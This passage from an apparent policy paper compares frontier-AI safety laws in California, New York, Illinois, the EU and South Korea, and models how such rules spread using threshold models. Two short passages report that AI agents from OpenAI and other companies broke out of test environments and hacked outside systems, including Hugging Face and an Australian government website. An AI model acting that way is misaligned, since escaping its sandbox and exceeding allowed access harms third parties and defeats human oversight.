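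| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

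A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. All three states require a company to follow the framework it has published, but none sets a limit on how much risk a model may pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that a model could still be dangerous even if an auditor confirmed that the company had done everything in its framework.

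The reporting deadlines differ more than the table shows. California's 15 days start when a company discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as a company has good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

News coverage has described some of these clauses inaccurately. Dougherty (2026) writes in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to qualify, but the amended New York act has no section on audits. Dougherty also gives 2028 as the start of the Illinois law, but state registration and whistleblower protections begin a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

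### What New York took from California

The opening findings of SB 53, in which legislators explain why they are acting, begin with the claim that California "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, begins with the same sentence about New York. The two sentences score 0.88 on the Jaccard measure used earlier for the TikTok orders, where the closest pair scored 0.79.

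Each of the ten findings in the New York bill reworks one of the sixteen in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in the same order. Both texts list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's possible benefits, an example that suits California much better than New York.

Two of the six findings that New York's drafters left out cite the work of an expert group that advised California's governor on frontier models. The drafters kept California's conclusions but dropped the reference to the evidence behind them, though local pride might well explain why a New York bill would omit a Californian report. Another of the six concerns whistleblowers, whom the New York act does not protect.

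Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act that legislators had passed with wording that "nearly verbatim" resembled SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened a veto if legislators did not accept her changes. The legislature's negotiators then kept some of their own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline.

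New York's legislators passed their bill in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so they had decided to regulate frontier models without California's example. The content of California's rules did spread to New York, and it made New York's law weaker. The June bill forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act has no such prohibition, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

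### Why the three states converged

Hochul explained the rewrite as a matter of legal clarity, writing in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Companies that sell one model nationwide did not want different rules in every state, a concern also described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025).

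These accounts point to competition and domestic politics. A state whose rules are much stricter than California's risks losing business, while one that matches them adds little to what the companies already have to do. New York could not have learned from the results of SB 53, because that law took effect on 1 January 2026, thirteen days after Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

Learning better explains California's own law, SB 53. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked experts to study the problem. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 weeks after the experts' final report, which stressed transparency and incident reporting. But California was learning from experts at home, so this was not diffusion between governments.

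Illinois's drafters worked from both California's and New York's laws. The engrossed bill starts the reporting deadline when a company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, wording that is in New York's act but not California's. The bill also says that companies are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more than the minimum, a phrase from California's law that New York's drafters removed.

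Illinois legislators said they were following the other two states. They estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to create a national standard while Congress did nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that aligned state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel", although the company preferred a federal law.

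The companies' support is easier to understand given that complying with a second or third law can cost less than complying with the first. A company that already publishes a framework for California can publish the same one for Illinois. TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, objected to the clause that was new, the yearly audit. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard.

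Party control also fits the pattern. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers in all three states, as one would expect from DellaVigna and Kim's results on state laws. But only five Republican senators voted against the Illinois bill, and the House passed it unanimously. Party may be a better guide to which states act first than to who would accept such a law, as it was with TikTok.

Federal pressure did not stop the states. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and a week later New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also surveys American state law, argues that only an act of Congress could generally override such laws. The alliance explanation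 overstates the influence of a patron whose threats have little legal force.

### South Korea, Japan and the safety institutes

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, passed in December 2024 and in force since 22 January 2026, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, a category that closely resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. The law also places safety duties on the largest models. The government's decree sets the threshold for those duties at 10^26 operations, the American figure, instead of the EU's 10^25.

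The American figure appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but all three state laws use the same words. The figure is arbitrary, so all four laws probably share a source. Korean officials may have thought the American threshold was sensible, or may have wanted one too high to affect Korean companies.

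South Korea's penalties are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, has no fines. It lets the government investigate and advise companies, and ministers presented it as part of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. Japanese officials themselves point to competition as the mechanism, and it led them to a lighter rule.

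Governments were much quicker to copy an institution that imposes no rules on companies, the institute for testing advanced models. Britain and the United States each announced one in the same week of November 2023. A year later an international network of such bodies met in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its members compare test methods and run tests together, which makes it the clearest channel for learning among the arrangements here.

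Political change in Washington has also affected the network. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network later replaced "safety" in its own name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Members can still share test results, but the way they now describe their work commits them to less.

### Washington's own controls

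In 2026, the US government intervened directly in the release of frontier models without a law on the subject. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

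Other governments would find this hard to copy. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), and a foreign ministry can't adopt a procedure it hasn't read. Few governments could use export controls this way anyway, since the controls work on a frontier model only when the government has jurisdiction over its maker. No one has pointed to a foreign precedent for these steps, so their most likely source is domestic security politics.

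Three proposals in Congress would put such powers into law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the states' template would remain in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, which no state does.

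The companies have also helped to shape these rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies write rules to suit themselves. The state laws spare small rivals below the $500 million threshold the heaviest duties, which counts against Sacks's reading of those laws. His objection could be stronger against a licence requirement for every advanced model.

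### Talks between governments

The United States and China have announced talks on AI but no rules. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

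The US and China did not publish matching statements about their leaders' meeting. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

The United States and China each fear what the other's models could do. This gives them a reason to talk other than imitation, but competition holds them back. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

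The European Commission has renewed its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials hoped that Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make agreement easier. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued that incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders and are likely to recur. Her argument relies on a common shock bringing governments together. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and a group of campaigners and researchers has asked EU leaders to support it.

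### The forecast of a Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules shape markets elsewhere. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecast that parts of the EU's AI Act were likely to spread in two ways. Companies would follow them in other countries because making one product is cheaper than making two (a de facto effect), and other governments would adopt similar rules (a de jure effect).

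They expected the de facto effect to be stronger where the EU market was large, its rules were strict and well made, customers would tolerate a costlier product, and separate versions were expensive to build. They described four channels for the de jure effect. Governments might adopt the EU's blueprint because they thought it good, which is learning or emulation. The EU might promote the blueprint in international bodies. Companies that already complied would find similar rules at home less of a burden. Finally, the EU might make trade conditional on such rules, which is coercion.

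The de jure forecast has done poorly so far. South Korea's law is the closest to the AI Act, but it uses the American threshold for large models. The clearest sign of EU influence in the United States is a small part of an Illinois bill, separate from SB 315, that would let developers meet one of their duties by agreeing to follow the EU's code. A third Illinois bill repeated California's findings, so California's text was the more popular model even there.

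Evidence on the de facto effect is thinner. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the AI Act had left "only faint traces" in model makers' privacy policies, whereas the GDPR had clearly shaped them. Only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act explicitly. But the study appeared a few months after the duties for model makers began and well before anyone could enforce them. Privacy policies are also unlikely to show the Act's full effect, because companies would describe tests for dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks.

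Those frameworks don't settle the matter either. A frontier developer trains one model for the whole world, so tests done for the EU also cover the version sold in Brazil, much as the forecast supposed. But leading companies were publishing frameworks before any law required them, as California and New York both acknowledge in their findings. The EU code and SB 53 may resemble each other because their drafters started from the same company documents. If so, counting one as derived from the other would repeat Galton's problem.

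Siegmann and Anderljung predicted how rules would spread more accurately than where they would spread from. Their third channel, in which companies' compliance with one law makes a second less burdensome, closely fits Illinois and New York, though those states followed California rather than the EU. They also raised the possibility of a "California effect" on federal rules, but no federal law has followed yet.

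They also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely, because the United States would probably not legislate more strictly than the EU. They have been right about legislation, but they did not foresee that American officials would take two models off the market by other means, which the EU has not done.

Much of the forecast is still untested. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effects from the duties on high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, but the EU has postponed those duties. Companies are unlikely to have begun following them abroad when they do not yet apply in the EU.

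## What the bans predict for coordination on frontier-model rules

The quick spread of DeepSeek bans is a guide to frontier-model rules only if the conditions that helped the bans spread also hold for those rules. DeepSeek was a foreign company, officials could switch to other chatbots, deleting the app took almost no money or effort, and a minister, governor or security agency could order a ban without passing a law.

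Most governments would also be regulating foreign companies if they adopted rules on frontier models, because American companies make most of the leading ones. But local businesses and ministries rely on those companies' software, and many of the governments rely on the United States for defence. In the United States, the same rules would bind domestic companies.

Frontier-model rules would leave fewer substitutes than the DeepSeek bans did. Such rules cover all the strongest models at once, so if the makers left a country rather than comply, businesses there would have to use weaker models.

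How much a safety rule would set American AI companies back depends on what it requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws now being proposed would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If American companies could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best, they could still train one about 9.8 times bigger (10 ÷ 1.02). That estimate fits rules that require companies to test and report. Rules that make companies wait would set them back more. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further and propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to cap the size of training runs.

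A governor can sign a device ban in a day, but rules on frontier models usually need a law and an agency to enforce it. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. When enforcement against model makers began in August 2026, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Leaders can act quickly on frontier models when the terms are voluntary. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

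### Competition between jurisdictions

Competition between governments to keep business played almost no part in the app bans, because no Dutch or Australian company lost anything when officials deleted DeepSeek. Rules on frontier models, however, raise fears that laboratories will move away and that the country will fall behind its rivals.

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies move to wherever the rules are lightest, will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this argument, noting that the "regulatory clarity" said to attract researchers and investors is often a euphemism for minimal oversight.

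A government has more reason to worry about companies moving away if its rule applies where they build models rather than where they sell them. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers its model in Europe. A French developer that moved to Texas would still have to meet them unless it gave up its European customers, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought the size of the EU market would discourage companies from leaving that market. A limit on training is easier to escape, because a company can train its next model in another country.

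American leaders talk more about falling behind. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He repeated the point to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" regulation, as in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), or "globalist" regulation, as in the Agence France-Presse report in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

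The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still accept strict American laws. But in the Agence France-Presse version, Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" ("super intelligence", his administration's term for AI), which supports the broader reading.

European lawmakers have the same worry. When they delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties in June 2026, the language around the change included "protecting Europe's competitiveness", according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026). Raposo thinks the delay mainly gave the EU more time.

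*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the same problem among companies. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to put into research. Developing faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. In the baseline case, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between laboratories that race and laboratories that coordinate. This figure is only illustrative, because the model is set up so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research.

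A country that slows its own laboratories may reduce its chance of leading in frontier AI while still bearing the risk from other countries' laboratories. It may therefore support a common rule but refuse to adopt the same rule alone.

Competition can also strengthen rules. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become more interested in it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, makes a comparable argument for governments, that well-designed regulation builds the trust innovation needs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Both Amodei and Virkkunen have an interest in making these arguments, and developers that chose a country for its stricter rules are harder to find than recruits who chose a company for its responsible practices.

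### A threshold model of adoption

Competition makes each government's decision depend on how many others have already acted. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as the main example. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

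A government's threshold follows from the rule used earlier for DeepSeek and Huawei, that a government acts when the policy's value for its security (s) plus its gain from pleasing a patron (p) exceeds the cost (c). Under competition, c falls as rivals adopt the same policy. Suppose a frontier rule costs 10 units to a government that acts alone, and one unit less for each rival that already has the rule:

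c(n) = 10 − n

If s + p is 7.5, the government's threshold is 3, because the rule costs 8 when two rivals have adopted it and 7 when three have. A device ban might cost 0.1 whatever other governments do, so the same government's threshold for a ban would be 0, even if it valued the ban far less than the rule.

Suppose ten governments have thresholds from 0 to 9, one each, where a threshold is the number of other governments that must adopt a rule before that government will. The government with threshold 0 adopts the rule, which is enough for the government with threshold 1. Their two adoptions are enough for the government with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have the rule. If the government with threshold 1 instead needed to see two adopters, the government with threshold 0 would still adopt the rule, but no other government would, because none would be willing to follow just one adopter.

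The table shows these two cases and two others.

| Thresholds of the ten governments | Average threshold | Total adopters after each round | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 1, 2, 3 and so on to 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 4, 10 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The case with four thresholds of zero resembles a device ban that is easy to adopt. Four governments act on their own, and the rest follow a round later. In the bottom row, the average threshold is the same, but no government acts because each needs one other to act first.

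A policy spreads to every government in a group if and only if, for each number of adopters k from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than k governments have thresholds of k or less (Macy and Evtushenko 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). In the stalled case, this condition fails at k = 1, because only one government has a threshold of 1 or less.

Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A fast wave of bans shows that many governments had low thresholds for a ban, but it is weak evidence of their thresholds for a policy with different drawbacks. Ten governments could all ban an app within a fortnight, while only one of them adopts a frontier-model rule. A stalled rule is also poor evidence of opposition, since the other nine may be waiting for more governments to adopt it.

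Events in 2026 fit this account. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and other companies broke out of their test environments and into outside systems, including an Australian government website. These incidents were at least as alarming as DeepSeek's popularity, but no wave of frontier laws followed. Illinois's governor had signed the most recent frontier law on 6 July, before OpenAI's agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Legislatures work slowly, so a few months without new laws do not show that governments are unwilling to pass them.

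Finland and Norway quickly won support for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries had signed their proposal by early October, Uuk reports. Signing commits a government to much less than a law does.

A stalled rule can start spreading again by chance. In Macy and Evtushenko's version of the model, the probability that a government acts in a given round is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

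where T is its threshold, L is the share of governments that have already acted, both in per cent, and m sets how strictly governments keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, a government that wants to see 20% and sees only 10% still has a 12% chance of acting. An election or a determined minister could tip the decision, and one more adopter would restart the stalled case. Governments can also drop out in this version, which might set off a wave of repeals.

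Granovetter also gave some people more weight than others, for example by counting friends twice as much as strangers. If the cautious government in the stalled case counts an ally's adoption twice, that one adoption is enough for it to adopt too, and all ten governments end up with the rule. For governments that rely on the United States, an American law could count as much as several other countries' laws.

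### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations for the app bans lead to different predictions about frontier-model rules. The table also includes competition, which matters much more for these rules than it did for the bans.

| Explanation | Who adopts first | Whether allies follow Washington | Whether texts match | Whether rules survive a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evidence | Governments that test models themselves or have suffered an incident | Only if American findings persuade them | Same findings, different wording | Yes, until the findings change |
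| Imitation of peers | A prominent government, then those that look up to it | Only if they regard it as a model | Closely, including arbitrary numbers and mistakes | Yes, while peers keep their rules |
| Alliance pressure | Governments that rely most on American protection | Yes, and they hold back while it objects | Shared American definitions and targets | Yes, unless Washington changes its demands |
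| Domestic politics | Governments whose party or voters want rules | No regular pattern | Mainly within party networks | Often not, if opponents win |
| Competition | Governments with no laboratory to lose, or with a market too large to leave | They wait for the United States and its rivals | Closely, so that companies face one standard | Only while rivals keep similar rules |

Alliance pressure already looks like a weak explanation for frontier rules. Finland and Norway belong to NATO, yet they proposed their monitoring body even though Washington opposes international regulation. A fairer test would be a demand from Washington that costs other countries money. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. If alliance pressure works, the countries in that group that depend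 on American protection should comply even when their data centres lose customers.

If governments adopt frontier-model rules with matching wording, it will be hard to tell why. They might be imitating one another, or competing for companies that prefer the same duties everywhere. A copied mistake would point to imitation, since no company benefits from it. Which law governments use as a template could also help identify the cause. Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to adopt similar rules, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States because China had borrowed from EU laws before.

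Whether a rule survives depends on its legal form as well as on the reason for it. A new president can revoke an executive order at once, as Trump did with Biden's on AI. South Korea's AI law took effect even though the presidency changed parties after it passed. But the new president's party already controlled parliament when the law passed, so this is weak evidence that laws survive a change of government.

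### The case that bans prepare governments for harder rules

A more hopeful view is that governments learn from banning apps. Australia, Georgia and the Czech Republic reused rules, lists or warning procedures from earlier cases when they acted against DeepSeek. South Korea's privacy regulator traced where the app sent users' prompts and negotiated changes with the company. On this view, officials who have done such work know whom to contact in other governments when a more dangerous model appears.

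Even a small gain of this kind could matter. If experience lowered every government's threshold by one, the thresholds in the stalled case would become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and all ten governments would adopt the rule.

Government purchasing is the most plausible route from bans to harder rules. A government that can remove DeepSeek from its offices can also refuse to buy any model whose maker will not submit it to safety tests. The executive branch can usually impose this condition without a new law, and companies that want government contracts would have a reason to comply.

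However, most of the offices that banned DeepSeek learned how to block software but gained little experience in testing what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Most device bans also trained officials to ask where a product came from. Officials who screen by origin would miss an American model with the same dangerous abilities as a foreign one, and American companies make most of the models that frontier rules are meant to cover.

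The view that bans prepare governments for harder rules is more persuasive for agencies that examined the app themselves, such as the South Korean regulator and the Czech cybersecurity agency. Their experience is more relevant to frontier models than that of a governor who issued an order. If the view is right, these two countries should be among the early adopters of binding tests for frontier models. South Korea already has a frontier law, but it passed before DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, so the ban cannot have helped.

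### What to watch for in 2027 and 2028

The observations below would help to separate the explanations. No single one would settle the matter.

| Date | Observation | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | A state under full Republican control passes a frontier-model law | Counts against domestic politics | Fits domestic politics |
| By the end of 2027 | American allies join the Finnish and Norwegian monitoring body while Washington still objects | Counts against alliance pressure | Fits alliance pressure |
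| By the end of 2027 | Allies adopt the American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips | Fits alliance pressure | Counts against it |
| 2 December 2027 | The EU's high-risk duties begin on time | Counts against competition | A second delay fits competition |
| Before 1 January 2028 | Another government copies Illinois's yearly audits | Fits imitation, since no audits have yet produced results | Counts weakly against imitation |
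| By the end of 2028 | A new audit law cites results from the first Illinois audits | Fits technical evidence | Counts weakly against it, since results may come late |
| By the end of 2028 | The EU restricts a frontier model and a regulator elsewhere acts on the same findings | Fits technical evidence | Counts against it, if the EU has acted |

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able to limit access to a model since August 2026, which makes the EU restriction in the last row possible. Regulators elsewhere did not copy Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so it would be informative if they copied an EU restriction.

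It will be harder to test by then whether frontier rules survive a change of government. California, New York and Illinois do not elect governors again until 2030, and the next American president takes office in January 2029. South Korea elects a new National Assembly in April 2028, and a new majority that kept the duties on large models would be evidence against the domestic-politics explanation. Virginia provides an earlier test for device bans, because a Democrat succeeded Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, in January 2026. If Youngkin's DeepSeek order is still in force at the end of 2028, party will have mattered less for keeping a ban than for issuing one, though a successor has little reason to repeal an order that burdens nobody.
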